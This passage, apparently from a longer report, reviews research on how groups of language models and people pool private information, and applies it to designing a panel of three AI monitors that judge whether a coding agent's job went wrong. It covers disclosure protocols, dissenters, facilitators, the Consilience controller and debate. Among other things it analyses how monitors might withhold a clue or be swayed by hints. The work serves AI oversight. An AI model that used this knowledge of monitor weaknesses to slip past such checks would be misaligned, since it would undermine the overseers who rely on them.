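The gain is large for all three models, but the unusually low scores for ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks exaggerate it. If GPT-4.1's 34% score on the full benchmark is the fairer baseline, the protocol adds about 46 points instead of 76, which is still more than any change of wording added.

Li and colleagues tried out different wordings with GPT-4.1 on the three handmade tasks. Fully informed models scored 73.3% there.

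| Instruction to members | Members right after discussion |
|---|---|
| None beyond the task | 23.3% |
| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Be conflictual | 1.7% |
| Be very conflictual | 25.8% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Others may hold different information | 36.7% |
| Share all your information | 46.7% |

Only the last two instructions helped much, and both concern information rather than manners. Telling members to share everything closed 63% of the gap between their accuracy before discussion and that of fully informed models, compared with 31% for ordinary discussion. The 46.7% and the 80.0% for Exchange-then-Decide aren't directly comparable because the task sets differ, but they suggest that a general instruction to share is weaker than a protocol that gives every member a turn and specifies what it must contain. Using software to attach each member's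 full findings is better still, where the designer can do so. This forced disclosure beat Exchange-then-Decide by about 13 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 18 tasks.

Adding rounds did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8% on the handmade tasks after five rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues interpret the drop between 15 and 20 rounds as a sign that long discussions strengthen a wrong consensus. But with only three tasks, the margins of error are so wide that all four scores could reflect the same underlying accuracy. A designer can at least conclude that if a group has failed to pool its facts after five rounds, 15 more rounds of the same discussion will not fix the problem.

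### How much the reason against the front-runner contributes

Exchange-then-Decide changes several things at once, and nobody has tested its parts separately. The most suspect part is the rule that each member must give a reason against the front-runner, because it could raise HiddenBench scores merely by making groups abandon their first choice.

Most of the score must come from facts rather than from this shortcut, which alone would score about 48%. Suppose that a group using the protocol either works out the answer from the facts or rejects its favourite and guesses among the rest. To reach 80%, it must work out the answer in about 62% of cases, since 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.48 is about 0.80. Lucky guesses would then supply about 18 of the 80 points. If some groups fail in other ways, such as by sticking with their favourite, guesses must supply fewer.

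But on tasks like the evacuation one, the rule may also bring out the private facts that the group needs. Each leader in that task holds seven shared facts and one private one. A leader who picks two facts at random in each of two rounds, without repeating any, states half of them, so the private fact has a 50% chance of coming up. All four private facts would come up only 6% of the time. But if the first leader is asked for a reason against the bridge, the high river is the only one available, because none of the shared facts counts against that route.

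Two other results suggest that opposition matters less than the facts. When members were told to be very conflictual, a quarter of them ended up right, but no group had a correct majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well in ordinary discussion with a secretary (71.3%) as under Exchange-then-Decide (72.7%), although the secretary never asked anyone to challenge the front-runner. The secretary helped GPT-4.1 much less, so that model needed something more, possibly the request for facts, the request for reasons or the final summary.

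A designer can compare the two requests by running the protocol with the request for facts alone, the request for reasons alone, and both together. The test must include cases in which the front-runner is right, because on an ordinary sound job each monitor would have to give a reason why "let it through" is wrong, and a model told to find one may inflate something trivial. Under a more even-handed rule, each member would give its strongest fact on each side, cite a log line for each, and be allowed to answer "none found".

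### Delphi and brainwriting with language models

Language models make Delphi faster. A study with human experts may take three or four months, mostly because the coordinator has to wait for busy people. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had models play both the experts and the coordinator. Each expert received the question, the evidence and a persona, which described a professional background. It wrote an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. The coordinating model then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone, and the experts revised their estimates.

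Every expert on a panel read the same evidence, so no member held private information. The headline result also does not test the exchange, because each panel answered once and the researchers averaged the answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of five to predict how often particular AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. These results show that averaged estimates from such models can be accurate, but not what Delphi's feedback adds.

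Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated three studies that had originally used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels. The models agreed with the human panels on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, one disagreement persisted until the written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous about its conditions. The estimates became consistent once the researchers reworded it. This is a practical argument for having overseers write down their reasons, since an estimate of 12.9% alone would not reveal that two monitors had understood "fault" differently.

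*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares five discussion methods on the same 40 short news items. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, discussed the items using free discussion, nominal group, Delphi, Policy Delphi (a variant that maps disagreements) and brainwriting. In brainwriting, members write alone and then pass their notes along a chain, so each member builds on a single anonymous note instead of reading everyone's. All five members read the same news item, so here too nobody held private information.

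Jiang and colleagues split the members' messages into single claims and tracked what happened to each claim. They ran each structured method in a basic form and again with extra rules meant to widen the discussion, such as protecting minority views or arguing both sides. The table shows averages over all stages for three of the structured methods. The agreement score is 1 when members make the same claims and take the same view of them.

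| Method | Agreement score | Distinct claims | Share of the news item retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 71% |
| Nominal group, basic | 0.52 | 10.4 | 77% |
| Nominal group, extra rules | 0.32 | 13.2 | 51% |
| Delphi, basic | 0.50 | 10.9 | 75% |
| Delphi, extra rules | 0.28 | 14.9 | 63% |
| Brainwriting, basic | 0.30 | 14.3 | 75% |
| Brainwriting, extra rules | 0.17 | 18.2 | 69% |

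The higher count of distinct claims is not clearly an advantage, because around nine in ten of them went beyond the news item to possible causes, predictions and proposals. The extra rules led groups to produce more of these claims and retain fewer of the original facts. The drop was largest in nominal groups, where the share of facts retained fell from 77% to 51%. An overseer that has to be original in a short message may likewise leave out a line of the log to make room for a theory about it. The experiment did not measure whether the claims were true or led to good decisions.

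The difference between brainwriting and the other structured methods matters more for oversight. In their basic forms, all the methods had an agreement score of about 0.36 after members had written alone. By the end of a discussion, the score averaged 0.63 for the nominal groups and both kinds of Delphi, but had fallen to 0.29 for brainwriting. New claims survived longest in the brainwriting chains, but they didn't spread from one chain to another. If the clue about the high river passed along one chain and the clue about the dam along another, no leader would see that the bridge was about to flood. Brainwriting suits an early search for possible faults, but a verdict that depends on combining clues needs a step in which somebody reads them all.

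### When members misread one another

Even without an open vote, members may infer a majority from the tone of the messages. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 480 scenarios in which four copies of a model had to approve a case, block it or send it for review. In one scenario, a bank's client wants to move $5 million through new anonymous wallets and gives only a vague explanation. The right answer is to send the case for review. All four copies saw the same facts, so none held private information.

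Each copy first decided alone, then decided again after reading comments, written by the researchers, that hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote. In other conditions, it read neutral comments, explicit recommendations from supposed peers, or the actual decisions that the other three copies had made alone. The table shows the accuracy of four of the nine models.

| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Hinting comments | Explicit recommendations | Others' real decisions |
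|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 75.2% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 72.8% | 29.2% | 26.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 57.2% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 56.1% |

For the first three models, hints did about as much damage as open recommendations, or more. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 47% of scenarios went from at least three correct copies to at most one. But with Llama 3.1 8B, neutral comments lowered accuracy as much as hints did, which suggests that any extra text distracted it.

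The copies were also bad at guessing what the others had decided alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about the majority answer of the other three 77% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 56% of the time, yet Qwen changed its answers far more. Misjudging the group and changing answers to match it are evidently separate weaknesses, and the experiment does not establish that one causes the other. The hinting comments may have persuaded the models partly through their points about the case.

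Opening with a round of honest votes would be a mistake for panels whose members hold private information. In *Phantom Consensus*, showing members one another's private decisions restored the accuracy of most models. This worked because about three quarters of those decisions were right, so a member could recover by following them. In a hidden profile, most private decisions are wrong, so honest early votes would spread the error, as they did in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's face-to-face groups.

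Remarks such as "this looks fine so far" can hint at a monitor's verdict, so the protocol should keep them out of the exchange along with the votes. If the designer wants a record of each monitor's private verdict, a separate copy of the model can produce one from the same evidence, without showing it to the monitor or its peers. The designer can later use the record to check whether the exchange changed anything.

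### An order for the three monitors

For the coding job, these results favour the following order:

1. Each monitor works alone and lists every departure from the task's instructions, with the log line that shows it. It gives no verdict and no probability.
2. A program waits for all three lists and then releases them together. It removes names and roles but keeps the source of each fact, since a reader may need to know that an item comes from the download record.
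3. Each monitor reads the combined list, asks the others for any fact that would change its meaning, and adds whatever its own log shows for or against a fault.
4. New copies of the model, which have not taken part in the exchange, read the final list and give their verdicts separately.

By the end of the second step, all three clues are listed together, and anyone who weighs them correctly arrives at 70.3%. No monitor has had to report or defend 12.9%. In the third step, the monitors can explain a clue away, for example if the command log shows that the user asked for the extra package. The new copies used in the fourth step have to read the list for themselves, but it is short compared with the logs.

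Nobody has tested this whole sequence with language models, and the evidence for withholding early verdicts comes mainly from experiments on people. A designer can test the order by running the same cases twice, once in this sequence and once with each monitor announcing a verdict first.

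## Assigning dissenters, experts and facilitators

A protocol that treats all members alike relies on each one to share its own facts. A designer can also give some members special roles. A dissenter argues against the option that the group favours, which may keep the group from agreeing too early. An expert holds a particular part of the evidence, and the others know to ask it about that part. A facilitator steers the discussion without arguing for an answer. Each role has helped in some experiments, but part of the gain may come simply from asking members for facts.

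### Real disagreement

Stasser and Titus expected conflict between members to draw out private facts, but in their 1985 experiment it did not. They had tried to create conflict by giving members different facts. According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), at most about a quarter of the 1985 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences. The 2006 experiment controlled the disagreement directly. Students acting as an airline's selection committee chose one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each member read only three good and three bad attributes of C, and four good and two bad ones of each rival.

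Each student first chose a favourite alone, and the experimenters then used these choices to form groups of three. The hidden-profile groups all held the same facts, divided in the same way, but differed in how much their members disagreed. In another 19 groups, every member received all the information.

| Members' first preferences | Groups that chose C | Private facts mentioned | Facts about C mentioned |
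|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 7% | 42% | 46% |
| Two for one wrong candidate, one for another | 28% | 57% | 58% |
| Three different wrong candidates | 25% | 59% | 58% |
| Two for one wrong candidate, one for C | 65% | 56% | 77% |
| Two different wrong candidates, one for C | 59% | 63% | 77% |
| Full information for everyone | 100% | None to mention | Not measured |

Disagreement helped even when every member's first preference was wrong. Among groups in which nobody first favoured C, the correct choice, 12 of the 46 whose members disagreed chose it, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The benefit of having one member who favoured C is much clearer, since 26 of the 42 groups with such a member chose correctly.

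Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. One unanimous group exchanged no facts, and three others exchanged some but none about candidate C. Members who disagreed had to discuss the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, which brought out some facts about C. A supporter of C had a more direct effect. Groups with a supporter mentioned about as many private facts as other divided groups, but more of those facts were about C. The supporter did not have enough facts to prove that C was best, so the group must have built the case together.

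Three monitors that each report 12.9% are like the unanimous groups in the experiment. To get real disagreement, a designer could copy the experimenters' method by running several models on each monitor's evidence and choosing a set whose first verdicts differ. Models with weakly correlated errors are the most likely to produce such a set. But disagreement can help only if members express it, and Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt later found that people make worse decisions when they see one another's preferences.

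Both findings can be true. Disagreement keeps people talking for longer in a free discussion, which helps if they would otherwise stop after a few minutes. But it is a weak substitute for forced disclosure, because even the groups that shared the most mentioned only 63% of their private facts. Real disagreement is therefore most useful where the designer cannot force disclosure.

### Devil's advocates

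Real disagreement is hard to arrange, so many organisations assign a devil's advocate, a member who has to argue against the group's favourite option regardless of their own view. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested the role using Stasser's murder mystery, in groups whose members each held a critical clue. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, explains that the advocate was told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading.

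People respond less well to assigned dissent than to sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate believed the assigned view and that another did not, but they did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. In an earlier study by the same research group, an advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their existing view.

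In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant exchanged views on a compensation claim with others whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments, so the difference in their effects must come from how people treat an argument when they know someone was assigned to make it. A designer can hide the assignment from language models by passing on the argument without the instruction behind it. These experiments measured individual thoughts and solutions, not group decisions that depended on private facts, so they are indirect evidence about pooling.

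Li and colleagues tested assigned dissent in groups of four language models. They varied how many members they told to take an adversarial stance, from none to all four.

| Model | No dissenters | Two of four | All four | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 49.2% with one |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 33.3% | 55.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% with four |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.0% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 36.1% with two or three |
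| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% | 88.9% with none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% | 77.8% with three |

Assigning one dissenter doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that dissent disrupts groups that already coordinate well. The score counts every member's answer, including the dissenter's, so a dissenter who answers wrongly just to oppose the others can lower it by at most 25 points. Gemini's score fell by 58 points, so other members must have changed their answers too.

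These figures rest on few discussions. The test apparently used only the three handmade tasks. Every model's scores except GPT-4.1's are multiples of 1/36, which fits nine discussions per score (three tasks, each run three times) with four members in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17.3% in ordinary discussion on 18 tasks that included the handmade ones. If it really scored 88.9% on those three, it can have scored only about 3% on the other 15. The table supports the conclusion that the effect of a dissenter differs between models, but it is not a sound basis for choosing the number of dissenters.

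Opposing the front-runner is good advice on all these tasks, but it can do harm on a coding job that should go through. Suppose that two monitors have found real clues, so the chance of a fault is 37.2% and the panel should let the job through. If the dissenter presents a harmless warning message as a third clue and the others believe it, they will put the chance at 70.3% and stop the job. The safeguards suggested for Exchange-then-Decide, a log line for every point and the option to answer "none found", would limit this. (Giving each side its own advocate and leaving the verdict to a judge is a different arrangement, debate.)

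### Experts: announcing who knows what

In most hidden-profile experiments, members do not know which of their facts are private. Stewart and Stasser showed in 1995 that people bring up more private information when the whole group has heard who knows most about each topic. Such an announcement should help because a member who knows that nobody else has seen a record has a reason to report more from it, and because the others know whom to ask.

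Language models gain something even from a vague version, as GPT-4.1 groups did when their instructions mentioned that others might hold different information. A protocol can be much more specific than that, because the developer knows which records each monitor can open. A program can use the access rules to write a short directory and put it at the top of every member's instructions. For the coding job, the directory would contain four lines:

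- Everyone has the agent's summary.
- Only the first monitor has the command log.
- Only the second monitor has the comparison of files before and after the job.
- Only the third monitor has the download record.

The directory should also list records that nobody holds, such as network traffic that the developer did not store. Otherwise, a monitor might assume a colleague has checked them. If the first monitor has only the last 10,000 lines of the log, its entry should give that limit.

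A directory lets members direct questions to whoever has the relevant information. In Chu and Shen's paper, the member with an error code could ask for the right manual entry only because it knew who had the manual. In the evacuation task, the leader who knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel might ask whoever has the traffic reports where the truck is now. The fire would then come up even if the member who knew about it had thought it irrelevant.

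The entries should describe the records each member holds, not its competence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which groups solved more hidden profiles when one member received all the information. They suggest that the others may have deferred to this member as an expert. Deference helps when the member is right, but a monitor with a corrupted log would have the same influence. With a label such as "holds the command log", the others know where a fact came from and can still question what it means.

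The designer also decides which model reads which record. In a *Consilience* test of four different models, accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 96.6% depending on which model received which private facts, but chance could explain this difference of five tasks out of 58. Using weaker models had a clearer effect. A group of four copies of Qwen3-32B was right on 94.8% of the tasks, while a group of one copy and three much smaller models was right on 75.9%. If only one member can open a record, the verdict depends on how well that member reads it, so the designer should not assign it to the cheapest model by default.

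### Facilitators in human groups

A facilitator can ask for facts, repeat them and decide who speaks next. Group leaders often do some of this. Larson and colleagues, who studied teams of physicians in the 1990s, found that leaders repeated more case information than other members did, and that they repeated more of the private information as a discussion went on. But a leader with a strong view can do harm. In a separate study that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite, groups whose leader had misleading information made better decisions when the leader invited participation than when the leader gave directions. A model that facilitates a panel should therefore not have a verdict of its own to defend.

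Two experiments with human groups met this condition by giving a language model none of the facts about the options. They reached different results.

| | *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| Task | Choose a city for a sporting event | Choose a faculty candidate |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
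| When it spoke | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| What it did | Asked everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons | Summarised, nudged quiet members or played devil's advocate |
| Members' first information | Favoured the same wrong city | Favoured three different candidates |
| Effect on decisions | Not significant | Correct groups rose from 32.6% to 56.5% |

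In the first experiment, 70 groups had the GPT-4o facilitator, and the rest had a human facilitator, a single message that encouraged everyone to share, or no help. The human facilitators were untrained participants. GPT-4o increased how much information groups shared, mainly by getting the least active members to take part. But neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the decisions, and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* concludes that the extra sharing was not enough to reveal the best city.

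The second experiment used a more selective facilitator. After new messages arrived, one GPT-5 call scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100. If the highest score exceeded 70, another call wrote the message for that intervention. For example, the nudge scored higher when somebody had gone quiet, and the devil's advocate scored higher when the group agreed quickly without objections. In 46 groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, and in another 46 each member had a private facilitator. With each version, 26 of the 46 groups were correct, compared with 15 of the 46 groups that had no facilitator.

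The better result may be due as much to the task as to the facilitator. Each of the three members had information that favoured a different candidate, so one of them initially favoured the right one. Groups with this mix of opinions also did well in the pilot-selection experiment, without a facilitator. In the city task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, which put these groups in the same position as the unanimous groups that chose correctly only 7% of the time. Members of the hiring groups also knew that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional attributes, and they could consult their information throughout the discussion.

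The scoring may also have made the gain from facilitation look larger. A hiring group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some groups without a facilitator may have counted as failures even though two of their three members were correct. An oversight panel that decides by majority would gain nothing from a third correct vote.

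Facilitators had a modest effect on disclosure. Groups without one mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 2.3 for groups with a shared facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase. Even with a shared facilitator, groups left out more than half of these facts on average. Private facilitators halved the repetition of public facts, after adjusting for how much the groups discussed. A program can require language models to list everything they have found, so a facilitator of models should start from those lists and focus on questions and missing connections.

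### How *Consilience* controls a discussion

*Consilience* is a program that facilitates groups of language models. Before each message, it decides what kind of contribution the group needs and which member should make it. It does not answer the question or add evidence. Each round has five steps.

1. Every member privately reports a probability for each option, and the program averages the reports.
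2. The program describes the discussion with six numbers: uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature consensus. It combines them into one score, J. New evidence lowers J and the other five raise it, so lower is better.
3. A controller proposes one of four interventions. The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small trained network or a language model.
4. An acceptance test checks the proposal against the alternatives and may replace it.
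5. A fixed rule chooses the speaker, whose message goes to the whole group.

The discussion continues until a stopping rule or a limit on rounds ends it. The members then vote, and their stated confidence breaks ties.

| Intervention | Request to the speaker | Who speaks | When the rule-based controller proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Evidence for or against the leading option | The member furthest from the average | Confidence is high but recent evidence is weak |
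| Clarify | The evidence behind a differing view | The member furthest from the average | Disagreement is high |
| Seek evidence | One new fact that bears on the decision | The member who has spoken least | Messages repeat themselves or add little |
| Route | A concise fact for or against an option | The member who has spoken least | In all other cases |

Each of the three monitors starts by putting the chance of a fault at 12.9%, so the average confidence in letting the job through is 87.1% and disagreement is zero. *Consilience* treats confidence above 70% as premature if it comes early in the discussion and the last message added little. The rule-based controller would therefore propose a challenge. All the monitors are equally far from the average, so a fixed order decides who speaks, and the first monitor reports the test run that stopped early.

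The other two monitors now have two clues each, and their estimates move to 37.2%. The first still has only its own clue and stays at 12.9%, so it is now the furthest from the average. A second challenge, or a request to clarify, would go to the first monitor again, which has nothing left to report. Seeking evidence or routing would go to one of the other two, whose clues are still missing. So the member who disagrees most is not always the one with unshared evidence.

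The tests in *Consilience* support the same conclusion. Removing the clarify intervention had no effect on average accuracy, but removing route lowered it by 4.6 percentage points, seek evidence by 3.8 and challenge by 1.2. Always calling on the member who disagreed most made J worse on average, while calling on members in order did nearly as well as letting the program choose the speaker.

### What the acceptance test guarantees

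The acceptance test tries all four interventions from the same point in the discussion. For each one, the chosen speaker writes a message, every member reports new probabilities, and the program calculates the new J. The regret of an intervention a is the amount by which it falls short of the best alternative:

regret(a) = J after a − lowest J after any of the four.

The program accepts the controller's proposal if the proposal's regret is no higher than a threshold, and otherwise uses the intervention with the lowest J. To set the threshold, the developer runs n earlier discussions and records the regret of the controller's proposal at the same round in each. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these regrets, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. With 19 discussions and α = 0.1, it is the 18th smallest. If the new discussion is comparable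 to the earlier ones, the regret of its proposal is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee is sound but covers a narrow quantity. J measures features of a discussion, such as confidence and repetition, and a group can score well on all of them and still be wrong. The appendix to *Consilience* states that the guarantee does not cover whether the final answer is correct. The guarantee also applies to only one round at a time. If rounds were independent and each stayed within its threshold 90% of the time, all of ten rounds would do so only 35% of the time. The threshold also comes from the controller's own past regrets, so a controller that usually chooses badly gets a lenient threshold.

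The earlier discussions must also resemble the new one, so a developer who changes the model, the prompts or the rule for choosing speakers must recalibrate. Replacing a proposal in an early round can itself lead the discussion into states the earlier discussions never reached, and then the guarantee may not hold for later rounds.

The test also takes many model calls. For a group of four, simulating one intervention takes six calls: one to write the message, four to get new probability reports and one to grade the message. Simulating all four interventions takes 24 calls per round, while a controller without the test would need six. After simulating all four, the program could use the one with the lowest J, so the threshold's only effect is to let some worse-scoring proposals through.

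### Whether the comparison was fair

With the acceptance test, the rule-based controller averaged 0.83 on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 0.26 for round-robin discussion, in which members speak in a fixed order. But the two figures apparently come from different sets of discussions. The round-robin scores for individual models fit multiples of 1/195, as they should if each model did all 65 tasks three times, while the controllers' scores fit multiples of 1/45. For example, the rule-based controller scored 0.289 with the smallest model, which matches 13/45, and no multiple of 1/195 rounds to 0.289. The controllers probably faced only some of the tasks, perhaps because calibration used the others, so the tasks they faced may have been easier or harder than average.

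*Consilience* also reports results without the acceptance test, and these avoid this problem. The scores of both the controllers and the baselines fit multiples of 1/195.

| Method, without the acceptance test | Average over 15 models |
|---|---|
| Vote before any discussion | 0.083 |
| Round-robin discussion | 0.285 |
| Fully informed members, no discussion | 0.731 |
| Trained network as controller | 0.785 |
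| Language model as controller | 0.816 |
| Fixed rules as controller | 0.843 |

The large gain over round-robin is therefore real on this benchmark, but the acceptance test contributes little to it. On the 12 models that appear in both sets, the rule-based controller averaged 0.82 without the test and 0.83 with it, so a developer can leave the test out and lose almost no accuracy.

The controlled groups also beat fully informed members, but the groups had more chances to reason. Fully informed members answered once, while group members read new messages and revised their probabilities over several rounds. The advantage was greatest for small models that did badly when given all the evidence at once. Qwen3-4B scored 0.826 in a controlled group and 0.369 with all the facts at once, while Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower in a group (0.897) than with all the facts (0.908).

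It is less clear whether choosing interventions adaptively produced the gain over round-robin, because the prompts also differed. The ordinary HiddenBench prompt says whose turn it is to speak and asks for one or two sentences. *Consilience* asks for evidence in every message and tells the speaker to point out any option that the evidence rules out. Exchange-then-Decide, a fixed protocol that also asks for facts, reached 73% to 80% on 18 of the tasks, though with different models. A designer would have to run a fixed rotation with the same prompts as *Consilience* to find out what the controller adds.

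On the travel-planning tasks, the rule-based controller averaged 65.4%, compared with 49.8% for plain discussion. This gain is smaller than the one on HiddenBench but may be more informative, because the public facts in these tasks do not favour a wrong plan, so a group cannot gain merely by rejecting its first favourite. It suggests that *Consilience* improves pooling, but by much less than the HiddenBench scores imply.

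Stopping too early can undo the benefit. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the program picked at random among the interventions that passed the acceptance test. Groups under the rule-based controller stopped after 3.2 rounds on average and were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 9.5 rounds and 82.8% under the language-model controller. Only one member speaks per round, so a group of four that stops after three rounds has not heard from everyone. For three monitors with separate logs, the designer can start with a fixed rotation that asks each one for facts not yet on the list, and allow a verdict only after all three have answered. An adaptive controller is worth adding if it beats that rotation on the designer's own cases, including cases where the front-runner is right.

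## Using debate to bring out evidence before a judge

Debate uses rivalry, rather than a facilitator's questions, to bring out members' facts. Two advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each has a reason to mention facts the other would rather leave out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

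Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In many experiments, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites three earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. In one of them, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence, which a rival who had also read it could have pointed out.

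### Why rivals should disclose

The economic argument for disclosure begins with one interested party and no rival. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product.

Suppose the facts amount to a quality score from 1 to 4. A salesman with a 4 will show it. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has at most a 3, so a salesman with a 3 does better to show it too, and the same reasoning applies down the scale. Buyers who treat silence as bad news therefore end up learning every salesman's score.

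Milgrom's proof covers the general case. The salesman can always show all the facts, so any other report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the facts would:

E[quality | report] ≥ E[quality | all the facts].

If the buyer understands how the salesman chooses reports, the two sides have the same average over all the products the salesman might have. The left side is never smaller than the right, so if it were larger in some cases, its average would be larger too. The two sides are therefore always equal, and the salesman hides nothing that matters.

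This buyer can tell whenever the salesman holds something back. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only k facts, and found an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party has a reason to change, in which the salesman reports the k most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported.

Competition between interested parties may make up for a less capable decision maker. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied several parties who try to sway one decision maker with verifiable facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the paper's condition for full disclosure, which is that some party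 must want the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between "stop the job" and "let it through" appears to meet this condition, because one debater gains if the job is faulty and the other if it is sound.

### Where the argument breaks down for separate monitors

The argument works for the coding job if both debaters can read every record. The debater arguing for a stop cites the test run that ended early, the edit outside the folder and the unrequested package. A program confirms that all three are in the records, and the judge arrives at 70.3%.

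Debate can fail if the three monitors are the debaters. Suppose the third monitor, which holds the download record, has to argue for letting the job through. The first two disclose their clues. The third withholds its clue because it hurts its own side, and nobody else can disclose it, so the judge stays at 37.2% and lets the job through. Reassigning the sides does not help, because whichever monitor defends the job has a reason to hide its clue.

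A sceptical judge could still work out what is missing. If the third monitor's download record were clean, the monitor would gain by showing it. A judge who reasons like Milgrom's buyer therefore takes its silence as a sign that the record contains a clue, multiplies the odds by 4 and reaches 70.3%. But the judge must know that this monitor holds the record, so a directory of who holds what is useful here too. Proving that a record is clean also requires the monitor to show all of it, which may be more than the judge can read.

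Some facts help neither side. For example, an hour's gap in the download record is weak evidence of a fault and no evidence that the job is sound. It supports sending the job to a person for review, but neither debater has to defend that verdict.

Facts that matter only in combination are even harder for debate to bring out. In the evacuation task, a debater arguing against the tunnel route would want to mention the fire that blocked the supply truck, but may not know about it. Rivalry gives debaters a reason to disclose facts they know to be useful, but the leader who knows about the fire cannot tell that it bears on any route, so that leader would leave it out whichever side it argued for.

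### Advocates with separate facts: an experiment on people

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested advocacy in groups whose members held different facts. They had 28 groups of three students make four choices each, such as which of three apartments to rent. The first three choices were hidden profiles, and in the fourth everyone's information favoured the right option. In half the groups, each member argued for each option in turn, three minutes at a time, whatever they privately preferred. The group then had four minutes to finish the discussion and decide. The other groups talked freely for up to 13 minutes.

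The roles rotated because a member like the third monitor, who knows something bad about an option but has to defend it throughout, will never mention the problem.

| | Advocacy groups | Free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts mentioned | 76% | 69% |
| Private facts mentioned | 44% | 38% |

The advocates also improved with practice, mentioning 37% of their private facts in the first task and 49% in the fourth. Groups in free discussion did not improve. Advocacy groups talked for longer, but they also mentioned more facts per minute.

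However, their decisions were not significantly better and did not improve significantly with experience. Across both conditions, groups solved only 7% of the hidden profiles, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Groups chose the right option only when at least one member had preferred it beforehand. With 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so advocacy may have helped a little.

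The members seem to have used the facts poorly. They had all written down a preference before the discussion, and in 74 of 81 cases the group chose the option that most of them had preferred. Videotapes showed that the advocates followed the instruction to argue independently of their preferences, which makes bargaining an unlikely explanation. Greitemeyer and colleagues think it more likely that members discounted new facts that contradicted their first choice. They suggest that such decisions might be better left to an individual who uses the group as a source of information. The judge in a debate has this role and can avoid the members' mistake by hearing the facts before forming a view.

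### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

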